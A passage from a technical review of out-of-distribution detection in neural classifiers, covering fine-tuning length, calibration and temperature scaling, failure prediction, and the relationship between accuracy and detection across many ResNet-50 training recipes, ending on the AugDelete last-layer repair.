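Researchers disagree about what an earlier study by Haas and colleagues shows. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as showing that features close to collapse harm detection, while Harun and colleagues and *NECO* cite it as showing that collapse can help.

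### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Most text classifiers begin as a language model already trained on a large collection of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller labelled dataset, often for only a few thousand steps. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, tested whether the length of fine-tuning matters. They fine-tuned three models (BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT) to classify film reviews, newsgroup posts or questions, and saved checkpoints at 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 steps, with three random seeds each.

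They compared the MSP and the energy score with two scores that measure how far an input lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input is from the mean of the predicted class, allowing for how widely the features spread in each direction. Their own method, TRUSTED, averages the features from all layers and scores how central the result is among the training examples.

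Longer fine-tuning hurt detection for every combination of score and model except Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa. The models had converged by 3,000 steps, and validation loss did not rise even at 20,000, so the standard curves again showed no sign of overfitting. The false positive rate worsened more than AUROC, so a detector deployed at one fixed threshold would degrade more than the change in AUROC indicates.

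Colombo and colleagues recommend early stopping, which seems sound in this setting even though it failed on CIFAR-10. Their validation loss stopped improving early, so a rule that ends training when the loss levels off would stop at around 3,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, the test loss was still falling after the peak, so the same rule would have let training continue.

The finding also extends to distance-based detection. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) found that this kind of detection declined as language models were fine-tuned, under every training objective it compared, while ID accuracy rose. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained model was nearly perfect at recognising text from a different domain. That is easier than recognising a new topic within the same domain, and the pretrained model has no classifier, so there is no MSP to compute.

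Some fine-tuning can improve detection in image models that learned from captions. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) studied CLIP, which can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with written class names. The detection score is the MSP computed from those similarities. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes only a small number of parameters, significantly improved detection over the untuned model. Because the comparison is between tuned models and an untuned one, it doesn't show whether detection would decline with longer tuning.

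### Why the results differ

The findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. The CIFAR-10 and text studies compared checkpoints within one run, while Xiong and colleagues compared finished runs of 100 and 200 epochs. A network at epoch 60 of a 100-epoch schedule differs from one that finished a 60-epoch schedule because its learning rate is still high. If both ImageNet-200 runs had already passed their peak detection performance, their final results could match even though each had declined.

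It is also possible that neither run reached the point where AUROC starts to fall. In *Average of Pruning*, that happened when the training error was close to zero. A small network on ImageNet-200 may never fit its training images that closely, because it sees a different crop of each photograph in every epoch. The v2 recipe makes the training images even harder to fit, yet AUROC fell slightly when that recipe ran for 200 epochs, so close fitting cannot be the only way that extra epochs lower AUROC.

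The linear trend in the studies by Henriksson and colleagues is compatible with a late decline in detection. Their checkpoints include the early epochs, when accuracy and detection both improve quickly, so a drop over the last few epochs would hardly change the overall line. Their trend was also clearest on Tiny ImageNet, which is near-OOD because it resembles CIFAR-10, and Unleashing Mask had nothing to recover on near-OOD images.

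Earlier studies, including one by Vaze and colleagues (2022), reported that more accurate classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs better. Zhu, Li and colleagues similarly point out that these studies compare different networks, while the decline happens within a single network. Their own example of the pattern across networks is weak, however. The DenseNet-101 is only 0.15 points more accurate than the WRN-40-4, which can hardly explain why its energy AUROC is more than four points higher.

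Detection probably declines sooner in fine-tuning because a pretrained model starts with good features. A model trained from scratch has to learn them first, and detection improves as it does. A language model at 1,000 fine-tuning steps has already learned most of its features, so further training has less room to improve detection.

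## Better calibration with worse detection

The overconfidence that grows late in training also distorts a classifier's probabilities on familiar inputs. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 whose average confidence was far above its accuracy. In a similar run, test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while cross-entropy on test images rose. Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss can bring confidence closer to accuracy. In several experiments, however, networks corrected in this way were worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

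### What the calibration error leaves out

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To estimate how far a real classifier is from this, researchers sort its $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

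Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. Ten predictions in two bins might look like this:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 4 (80%) | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 3 (60%) | 0.05 |

Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10, or 10%.

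All ten inputs are ID, because the classifier has no correct answer for an input from an unknown class. Suppose two models make exactly these ten predictions, so they have the same accuracy and ECE. Model A gives four OOD inputs MSPs of 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40, and model B gives them 0.97, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.50. Model A ranks every ID input above every OOD input, so its AUROC is 100%. Model B ranks the ID input higher in only 20 of the 40 ID-OOD pairs, so its AUROC is 50%, no better than guessing.

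Lowering the ECE can itself worsen detection. Suppose a third model makes the same ten predictions and assigns confidences of 0.70 and 0.62 to two OOD inputs, for an AUROC of 75%. Reducing the ID confidences from 0.95 to 0.80 and from 0.65 to 0.60 brings the ECE to zero. If the OOD confidences stay the same, the AUROC falls to 50%. If they fall too, detection may not suffer. The ECE is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

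### Tuning label smoothing and mixup for calibration

Lee and Cheon measured accuracy, ECE and AUROC across their range of smoothing strengths. As $\alpha$ increased, ECE fell to a minimum and then rose. At that minimum, test accuracy was higher than without smoothing on all three datasets, but AUROC had already dropped. An engineer who tuned $\alpha$ on ID validation data would see accuracy and calibration improve, but not the drop in detection performance.

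Better calibration came with worse detection only up to the amount of smoothing that minimized ECE. With more smoothing, ECE worsened and AUROC fell steeply on SVHN and CIFAR-10. This fits the earlier explanation that smoothing shrinks ID logits by a larger fraction than OOD logits, whether or not the network needs to be less confident.

The usual setting of 0.1 can already be past the best point for calibration. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on both CIFAR datasets and reported these figures, in percent:

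| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.12 | 2.3 | 78.28 | 4.9 |
| Mixup, $s$ = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.16 | 1.9 | 79.57 | 3.5 |
| Mixup, $s$ = 1 | 96.04 | 10.0 | 79.54 | 9.1 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 95.51 | 8.9 | 79.08 | 6.6 |

The milder mixup strength is 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. Smoothing at 0.1 raised accuracy but nearly quadrupled the ECE on CIFAR-10, probably because the plain network had little overconfidence to remove. The same researchers found that smoothing generally improved calibration on other networks.

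Thulasidasan and colleagues found that mixup gave the lowest ECE at strengths between 0.2 and 0.4, and that stronger mixing made the networks underconfident. Pinto and colleagues used a strength of 0.3, within that range, and found that mixup lowered AUROC in 11 of 12 detection tests. The comparison is indirect because the two groups trained different networks, and Thulasidasan and colleagues' own detection test favoured mixup.

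Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested a version of mixup that blends images but gives each blend the one-hot label of the image that contributes more to it. This version did not have the calibration benefit of full mixup, so that benefit depends on the mixed labels. The earlier comparison of PixMix with mixup suggests that the mixed labels also cause much of the harm to detection.

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) reports that adding a calibration term to the loss improved ID calibration but did not help OOD detection, because the term acts only on ID data. Adding a term that lowers confidence on OOD inputs greatly improved detection.

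*VOLTA* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. The paper's own method was better calibrated but had an AUROC of 80.2%, while two methods with ECEs above 4% had AUROCs of 84.2% and 86.1%. This is limited evidence because it comes from one pair of datasets in a paper promoting its own method.

Calibration can improve without worsening detection, though. Lee and Cheon's distilled students had a lower ECE than plain networks and detected OOD inputs about as well as their exposed teachers. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* combines a supervised contrastive loss with a calibration method and reports higher AUROC and lower FPR95 on unfamiliar classes. Its method was hard to combine with mixup on some datasets.

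### Temperature scaling

Engineers can also calibrate a finished network without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{v_j/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{v_i/T}}$$

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number $T$, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out ID data. A value above 1 lowers confidence, and a value below 1 raises it. Accuracy does not change because the largest logit stays the largest. Guo and colleagues found that this method was often the most effective of the calibration methods they compared.

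Changing $T$ rescales every logit, like the doubling that reordered two inputs by MSP in an earlier example. Reordering needs at least three classes, because with two the MSP depends only on the gap between the logits. Here a temperature of 4 reverses the order:

| Input | Logits | MSP at $T=1$ | MSP at $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.452 |
| B | (2, 0.9, −10) | 0.750 | 0.553 |

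At $T=1$, B's second class, at 0.9, takes more probability than A's other two classes combined, so A ranks higher. At $T=4$, A's other two classes both gain a substantial share while B's third class remains negligible, so B ranks higher. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images are ranked differently at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3.

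Scaling leaves the max-logit order unchanged, as doubling did, so A and B tie before and after it. The energy score computed from the scaled logits can order inputs differently than the score from the original logits, and it does for A and B.

Very high temperatures can improve detection. If $d_j$ is the gap between the largest logit and logit $j$, then for large $T$

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}} \approx \frac{1}{C - \frac{1}{T}\sum_j d_j}$$

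so inputs rank by the sum of their gaps, which is 4 for A and 13.1 for B. The paper that introduced ODIN, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images. At lower temperatures, a further term that depends on the squared gaps works against detection, and a large $T$ makes it negligible. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that ODIN works well at $T=1000$, whereas calibration uses a much milder temperature. At 1,000, the probabilities are nearly equal for every class and no longer say anything useful about accuracy.

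In an experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues, a temperature fitted for calibration lowered the AUROC of an STL-10 network from 80.6% to 56.2% on unfamiliar ImageNet classes and from 73.3% to 54.2% on Gaussian noise. They attribute the drop to lower confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but lower confidence alone does not change AUROC.

A loss of 24 points would require a lot of reordering, and tests on failure prediction suggest that calibration temperatures cause little. When Zhu and colleagues fitted $T$ on validation data for three networks on each CIFAR dataset, the MSP's AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Even when they fitted $T$ on the test set, the AUROC rose by at most about 0.2 points. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, likewise found that simple rescaling rarely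 changes how a model ranks its predictions. The large drop on STL-10 is therefore a poor guide to the usual effect of temperature scaling.

Because scaling can change how inputs rank by MSP, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports detection results for both raw and scaled probabilities. Anyone who uses an MSP threshold also has to reset it after scaling.

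### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

Good calibration does not guarantee good failure prediction, even though both concern correctness on ID data. A classifier that is right 70% of the time could give every prediction a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-110, a WRN-28-10 and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs each. On CIFAR-100, focal loss cut the ResNet's ECE from 15.0% to 5.7%, but its AUROC for failure prediction was 84.6%, compared with 84.9% for plain training. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered that AUROC from 90.1% to 81.4%. Smoothing reduced confidence on correct predictions, which is consistent with Xia and colleagues' account.

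The same tests show how much methods designed for OOD detection can harm failure prediction. These AUROCs are for the ResNet-110, and the OOD figures are averages over six unfamiliar sets:

| Method | CIFAR-10, errors | CIFAR-10, OOD | CIFAR-100, errors | CIFAR-100, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, MSP | 90.1 | 89.9 | 84.9 | 74.2 |
| LogitNorm | 88.8 | 94.3 | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| ODIN | 79.5 | 91.1 | 69.0 | 76.6 |
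| Energy | 84.7 | 91.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| Max-logit | 85.0 | 91.1 | 77.7 | 76.6 |

Every alternative to the plain MSP is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse at detecting errors. On CIFAR-10, ODIN scores about one point higher than MSP at detecting unfamiliar inputs and more than ten points lower at detecting errors.

Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by comparing the best possible rules for the two tasks. To avoid errors, a system should accept an input when its most likely class is likely enough. To avoid unfamiliar inputs, it should accept an input when it is sufficiently more probable under the ID data than under the OOD data:

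$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \ge 1-c \qquad\qquad \frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of rejecting an input and $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are ID.

Suppose inputs are single numbers and two equally common classes follow bell curves centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. An input at 0 is equally likely to belong to either class, but ID inputs are still fairly common there, with about 27% of the density at a class centre. An input at 5 almost certainly belongs to the upper class if it is ID, but the density there is only about 1% of that at the centre. If OOD inputs are equally likely anywhere, the rule for errors rejects 0 before 5, and the rule for unfamiliar inputs does the reverse. An ideal classifier's MSP would be nearly 1 even at 50, where there is no training data.

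Training with outlier exposure shows this conflict. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that it raised the FPR95 for failure prediction from 30.2% to 38.8% for a WRN on CIFAR-10, and lowered AUROC by one to two points on all three networks on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure also packed each class's features more tightly relative to the distances between classes, which they argue leaves wrong predictions closer to correct ones. Their own method, OpenMix, gives the outliers an extra "reject" class and blends them with ID images to bring them nearer to the images the network gets wrong. In the later tests by Zhu and colleagues, OpenMix raised the ResNet-110's failure-prediction AUROC by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100.

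Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve all three properties at once, with a training method that averages the weights from late epochs and favours weights whose loss changes little when they are disturbed. On CIFAR-10, all three improved for the ResNet-110. Its ECE fell from 3.8% to 0.5%, its AUROC for errors rose from 90.1% to 94.1%, and its AUROC for OOD inputs rose from 89.9% to 93.8% with the MSP. On CIFAR-100, the DenseNet's ECE fell from 8.0% to 2.1% and its AUROC for errors rose from 86.2% to 87.8%, but its AUROC for OOD inputs fell from 76.8% to 71.3% with the MSP and from 80.9% to 79.8% with the energy score.

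A system that must abstain on both errors and unfamiliar inputs therefore needs a separate test for each, and probably a separate score. It could use the MSP to catch likely errors and the energy or KNN score to catch unfamiliar inputs, and answer only when both scores pass their thresholds. If each threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, together they accept between 90% and 95%, depending on how much their rejections overlap. The standard OOD benchmarks also count a misclassified ID image as one the detector should accept, although this system would do better to reject it.

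## Accuracy as a guide to detection across many models

Calibration error is a poor substitute for a detection test. Accuracy would be a more convenient one, because engineers already measure it. Several large comparisons published between 2021 and 2024 suggested that more accurate classifiers are also better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, which would mean that ordinary progress in classification also improves detection. However, a 2026 comparison of 56 networks found this pattern only among the less accurate ones.

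### The case that better classifiers detect better

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, studied classifiers that have to name the known classes and also flag images from new classes. They trained a small convolutional network on some of the classes in each of several datasets and held out the rest as unfamiliar. For example, they trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and 20 of the 200 in Tiny ImageNet.

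Across the datasets and three training methods, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line. Differences between the datasets probably explain part of this correlation. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and to tell from unfamiliar digits, while both tasks are hard on Tiny ImageNet. A correlation that comes from such differences doesn't show that making a classifier more accurate on one dataset improves its detection there.

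Their ImageNet test avoids this problem by using networks that all learned the same 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images came from two sets of 1,000 other classes in the larger ImageNet database. The "easy" set was chosen to be far from the training classes in ImageNet's tree of categories, and the "hard" set to be close to them. The correlation was 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard one. Within the ResNet family alone, it was at least 0.99 on both.

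Vaze and colleagues also suggest why this happens. On CIFAR-10, training lengthened the feature vectors of known classes much more than those of unknown classes. Cross-entropy with one-hot labels rewards longer features for images that the network classifies well and shorter features for images that it classifies with low confidence. A stronger classifier should therefore have a larger gap in feature length between known and unknown classes, and longer features tend to produce larger logits. Label smoothing and label mixing weaken the reward for long features, so this explanation may not apply to training recipes that use them.

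Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 pretrained ImageNet classifiers with the MSP. They built a separate test for each network:

1. They took classes from the larger ImageNet-21k database that do not overlap with the 1,000 training classes, and averaged the network's MSP over 150 images of each.
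2. They sorted the classes by that average. A high average means that the network tends to mistake the class for something familiar.
3. They formed groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes and picked 11 groups, from the easiest to the hardest.
4. They measured AUROC on 50 other images per class.

The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65. It stayed between 0.6 and 0.73 on all but the two hardest levels. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, it dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43.

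A drop like that is partly expected when the networks being compared have similar accuracy. But the MSP's AUROC for failure prediction correlated more strongly with detection among the most accurate fifth of the networks (0.54 to 0.77) than across all of them (0.4 to 0.5). Among strong classifiers, it was a better guide to MSP detection than accuracy was.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, lowered accuracy in a different way, by training on wrong labels. They used 22 versions of small image datasets: four with clean labels, six with real labelling errors and 12 with artificial ones. Between 9% and 40% of the labels in the noisy versions were wrong. Using three architectures, three random seeds and two checkpoints per run, they produced 396 classifiers and tested them with 20 scores on seven OOD sets.

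Noisy labels usually harm classification, and here they also harmed detection. On CIFAR-10, replacing clean labels with human labels, 40% of which were wrong, lowered the max-logit AUROC from 91.3% to 83.5% and the KNN AUROC from 93.6% to 86.3%. If noisy labels harm both accuracy and detection, the two will be positively correlated across the collection of models.

### What else differed between the networks

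Most of this evidence comes from comparing networks that differ in more than their training recipe. The ImageNet networks differ in size and design. A deeper ResNet is usually more accurate and may also learn features that separate unfamiliar images better, but that is weak evidence about the effect of adding CutMix to a ResNet-50. The label-noise study changed both the training data and the architecture.

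Pretraining is a further complication. Some of the ImageNet networks were pretrained on the larger database that supplied the unfamiliar classes, so they had already been trained on those classes. Vaze and colleagues point this out for a vision transformer (ViT) that did not follow their trend. The same caution applies to Galil and colleagues' finding that pretraining on ImageNet-21k improves detection.

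Galil and colleagues compared some pairs of networks that differed in a single training method. Distillation helped most at the majority of the harder levels, which fits the earlier results for distilled students. These comparisons did not include label smoothing, mixup or CutMix.

One experiment by Vaze and colleagues did keep the architecture and data fixed. They improved the recipe of their small network step by step on Tiny ImageNet. The results below are averages over five choices of known classes and use the max-logit score:

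| Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, random crops | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs, cosine schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Same, with RandAugment | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs, with restarts of the schedule | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Same, with learning-rate warm-up | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Same, with label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Same, with five networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 |

The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.93, so differences in architecture can't fully explain the positive trend in the older studies. Most of the early gains came from fixing a poorly trained network. The first recipe misclassified more than a third of the known images, and doubling the epochs and improving the schedule added 13 points of accuracy.

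Label smoothing raises max-logit AUROC by 4.6 points here but lowers it by 3.0 points on ImageNet-200. Vaze and colleagues tuned its strength for accuracy on held-out known classes, and the best strength on their other small benchmarks was zero, so the gain comes from one small problem with 20 training classes. Xu and colleagues found that smoothing at 0.1 made max-logit detection slightly worse on Tiny ImageNet, so the benefit may also depend on the strength or on the rest of the training recipe.

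### Fifty-six networks with the same architecture

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger kept both the architecture and the training data fixed. All 56 of their networks are ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet-1K, and nobody had tuned any of them for detection. The collection consists of:

- the original 90-epoch baseline
- 15 networks from an adversarial-training series, including one with no perturbation
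- 22 networks with various augmentations
- seven networks with contrastive or self-supervised features
- ten networks with newer full recipes
- one network with frozen random filters

They tested each network with 21 scores on eight OOD sets. Five are the near-OOD and far-OOD sets that OpenOOD v1.5 uses for ImageNet. Two more, which they call extreme, show handwritten digits and clothing, and the last consists of synthetic images that test specific weaknesses, such as sensor faults. They retuned any adjustable settings in a score for each network, using held-out ID and OOD images, so a score designed around the baseline could be adjusted to the other networks.

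Detection first improves with accuracy and then declines. The turning point is around the baseline's accuracy of 76.19%. The middle column below gives the correlations that Krumpl and colleagues report. They calculated these over individual results, each for one network, one score and one kind of OOD input. The last column applies the same measure to each network's average AUROC, which the supplement lists:

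| Networks | Number | Correlation, individual results | Correlation, network averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy up to 76.19% | 30 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy of 76.19% or more | 27 | −0.082 | −0.58 |
| All | 56 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The first two rows both include the baseline. The relationship has the same direction in every column but varies in strength. Individual results vary a lot because some OOD sets are much harder than others and some scores are much better than others. This variation hides the effect of the network, but averaging removes most of it. Among networks more accurate than the baseline, the more accurate of two usually has the lower average AUROC.

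Adversarial training produces most of the rise. Among the 15 networks in that series, the correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is 0.96, because larger perturbations lower both. Among the other 15 networks up to the baseline, it is 0.42, which could easily be chance with so few networks. For individual results, the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports a correlation of 0.38 for adversarial training and no statistically significant correlation for augmentations, self-supervised learning or newer recipes.

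The ten newer recipes average an AUROC of 81.7%, more than seven points below the baseline's 89.1%. Krumpl and colleagues describe the decline above the baseline as slight, which fits the correlation of −0.082 but not the size of this loss.

Accuracy explains little of that loss. Eight networks have accuracies between 77.37% and 77.69%, yet their average AUROCs range from 79.0% for supervised contrastive training to 89.7% for AugMix. All nine networks with more than 79% accuracy use one of the newer full recipes, so the collection can't show how well a ResNet-50 would detect unfamiliar inputs if it reached 80% accuracy another way.

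Calibration is no better as a guide to detection. Calibration error has a correlation of −0.17 with AUROC across all the individual results, and almost all of that correlation comes from the adversarially trained networks.

### Correct and misclassified ID inputs

There is a simple reason why accuracy should help some scores. Every ID input is either correctly classified or misclassified, so a network with accuracy $a$ has

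$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

The two terms on the right measure how well a score separates OOD inputs from each kind of ID input. If a score gives misclassified inputs low values, a network with fewer errors gets a higher AUROC even if nothing else changes.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured the two parts separately and found that most scores have trouble telling misclassified ID images from OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues repeated the analysis on their ResNet-50s. GRAM, one of the scores in the table below, records how strongly pairs of feature channels respond together in many layers of the network. It then checks whether a new input's values fall within the range it saw for each class during training. The figures summarise results over all 56 networks and the four kinds of OOD input:

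| Score | Correct ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD | Correct vs misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

All three scores separate correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones about equally well. When the ID images are misclassified, the MSP's performance drops by 23 points, while GRAM's doesn't drop at all. GRAM is no better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it is useless for predicting failures, but it can still separate misclassified images from unfamiliar ones.

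Based on the figures in the table, each extra point of accuracy adds about 0.23 points to the MSP's AUROC, 0.05 to KNN's and nothing to GRAM's. This fits the pattern below the baseline, where detection improves steeply with accuracy for the MSP and GEN but only modestly for KNN.

The effect of accuracy is too small to explain the whole change in AUROC. The 21 points of accuracy lost at the largest perturbation would lower the MSP's AUROC by about five points, but the average AUROC over all the scores fell by 18 points. Adversarial training must also make the two groups of ID images harder to separate from OOD images.

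Across the 56 networks, the average detection AUROC for correctly classified inputs has a correlation of 0.87 with the average for misclassified inputs. Both rise and then fall as accuracy increases, but the AUROC for misclassified inputs is about ten points lower on average.

Networks trained with mixup or CutMix are an exception, with almost no gap for any score. Their overall AUROC is lower than the baseline's, so the gap is probably small because correctly classified images lost their advantage. This is consistent with the earlier finding that mixed labels lower the network's confidence on ordinary photographs.

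The two studies differ on how accuracy relates to detection when correctly classified and misclassified inputs are considered separately. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the label-noise study found a strong overall correlation that came almost entirely from correctly classified inputs. In their own data, the correlations are weak or not significant for either group. They also found that every score separates misclassified images from OOD images better than chance on the baseline network, so the scores do more than detect errors.

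### How the recipe and the score interact

The best score for one network can be among the worst for another. Krumpl and colleagues measured how much this matters with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC into shares for each factor and for combinations of factors:

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Kind of OOD input (near, far, extreme or synthetic) | 34.22 |
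| Recipe and score in combination | 21.05 |
| Recipe alone | 9.69 |
| All three in combination | 8.66 |
| Score alone | 7.08 |
| Score and kind of OOD input in combination | 5.30 |
| Recipe and kind of OOD input in combination | 3.39 |
| Unexplained | 10.62 |

The interaction between recipe and score accounts for more variation than their separate effects combined. For example, NNGuide beats GEN by 3.4 points on the v1 ResNet-50 but trails it by 16.7 on v2. If the separate effects simply added up, GEN would beat NNGuide by its average lead, 6.7 points, on both networks.

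Including near-OOD sets lowers the interaction's measured share because most combinations do poorly on them. The share rose to about a third when Krumpl and colleagues left those sets out, and fell to 16.5% when they left out the far-OOD sets instead. It also depends on which networks are in the collection, and adding more networks like the baseline would shrink it.

The scores that lose most above the baseline are the ones that reshape the network's activations, such as ReAct and SCALE, which rescales them. GEN and GRAM lose almost nothing. KL matching, which compares an input's softmax probabilities with the average probabilities for each class, doesn't decline at all. The supplement gives FPR95 for two of the scores that suffer, with nature photographs from iNaturalist as the OOD inputs:

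| Network | Max-logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| Mixup | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| Torchvision v2 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

ReAct accepts about half as many unfamiliar images as the max logit does on the baseline network, but more than the max logit on the v2 network. In the baseline, the average activation of a feature is nearly constant for in-distribution images, but lower and more uneven for unfamiliar ones. Mixup, CutMix and the v2 recipe progressively change that pattern, so ReAct's cap on large activations no longer removes what makes unfamiliar images look familiar.

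The v2 network's feature vectors are about a third as long as the baseline's and vary about a quarter as much in total, and activations near zero are more than 100 times as common. Krumpl and colleagues call the features compressed, which fits their length and spread, but the remaining variation is distributed over about twice as many directions as in the baseline.

These differences complicate any ranking of scores. Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 scores on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE came first with an average rank of 5.15, even though it loses heavily under newer training recipes. This rank means that SCALE is often among the best, but it doesn't measure how badly SCALE does when it fails.

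GRAM's average rank was 6.54, with less uncertainty, and its AUROC averaged only 1.7 points below its baseline result. fDBD, which measures distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, averaged 2.2 points below. MSP, temperature scaling and KL matching ranked low. A score can therefore be stable across training recipes without being especially good on any of them.

Several scores, including ASH, SCALE and ReAct, do best or nearly best on the baseline. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers developed them on networks like it, which is plausible because ResNet-50 with the original recipe is the usual test case. But the baseline also has the highest average AUROC in the collection apart from the AutoAugment and AugMix networks, so many scores would do well on it anyway.

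Galil and colleagues had already seen a similar interaction between network and score. Replacing the MSP with the max logit worsened detection for most of their 525 networks but greatly improved it for some. The largest gain they mention, 10.6%, was for the vision transformer ViT-L/32, which gave the best detection in their study when used with the max logit.

### Vision transformers and the remaining disagreements

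In the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl and colleagues ran a small test of whether their findings apply beyond ResNet-50. They used four ViT-B/16 vision transformers, each trained on ImageNet-1K with a different method. They found that the transformers were more accurate but no better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Distance-based and statistical scores, such as KNN and GRAM, still performed well, while scores that reshape activations performed much worse.

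Four networks are too few to show whether detection rises and then falls with accuracy among transformers. The comparison with ResNet-50 also changes the architecture, which the main study was designed to avoid. Still, the comparison is a useful contrast with Galil and colleagues' finding that some transformers detect better than any other networks. Some of their transformers had been pretrained on the larger database that supplied the unfamiliar classes, and they used the MSP for their main results instead of an average over 21 scores.

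According to Krumpl and colleagues, a 2024 study by Wang, Vaze and Han found a negative correlation in large-scale tests between how well models classify known classes and how well they recognise unknown ones. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original open-set paper.

They reconcile the conflicting results by arguing that each study covered a different part of the same curve. The label-noise study mostly compared networks with low to moderate accuracy, where detection improves with accuracy. The studies by Vaze and Galil mixed architectures of many sizes and used few scores. Wang and colleagues compared a narrow set of highly optimised networks in work on outlier exposure, so they missed the improvement at lower accuracies.

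This account fits the recipe experiment on Tiny ImageNet reasonably well, because that experiment began with a poorly trained network. It also fits Vaze and colleagues' remark that their trend looked less clear at very high accuracies. They could not tell whether the relationship was weakening or AUROC was too close to its maximum to show a pattern.

A single curve doesn't describe every model, though. The turning point of 76.19% is the accuracy of one network on one dataset, so an engineer can't use it to predict where detection would start to decline on another. Even on ImageNet, AugMix and AutoAugment have accuracies above the turning point and detect slightly better than the baseline, while a network with frozen random filters has an accuracy below the turning point and detects nine points worse on average.

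## Repairing a trained model or its recipe

Engineers may be able to keep the accuracy of a newer recipe while repairing its weaker detection. Label smoothing and label mixing harm detection largely through their effect on the logits, and retraining only the layer that produces the logits takes far less work than retraining the whole network. Other repairs change the training loss or how a score uses the logits.

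### AugDelete: retraining the last layer

Xiong and colleagues call their repair for finished networks AugDelete. It has four steps:

1. Freeze every layer except the last.
2. Pass each training image through the frozen layers once, without the recipe's augmentations, and store its features.
3. Train the last layer on the stored features with cross-entropy and one-hot labels, for 15 epochs.
4. Put the layer back and compute detection scores as before.

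For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, the stored features are 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers, or about 10 gigabytes. The last layer holds about 2 million of the network's 25.6 million weights.

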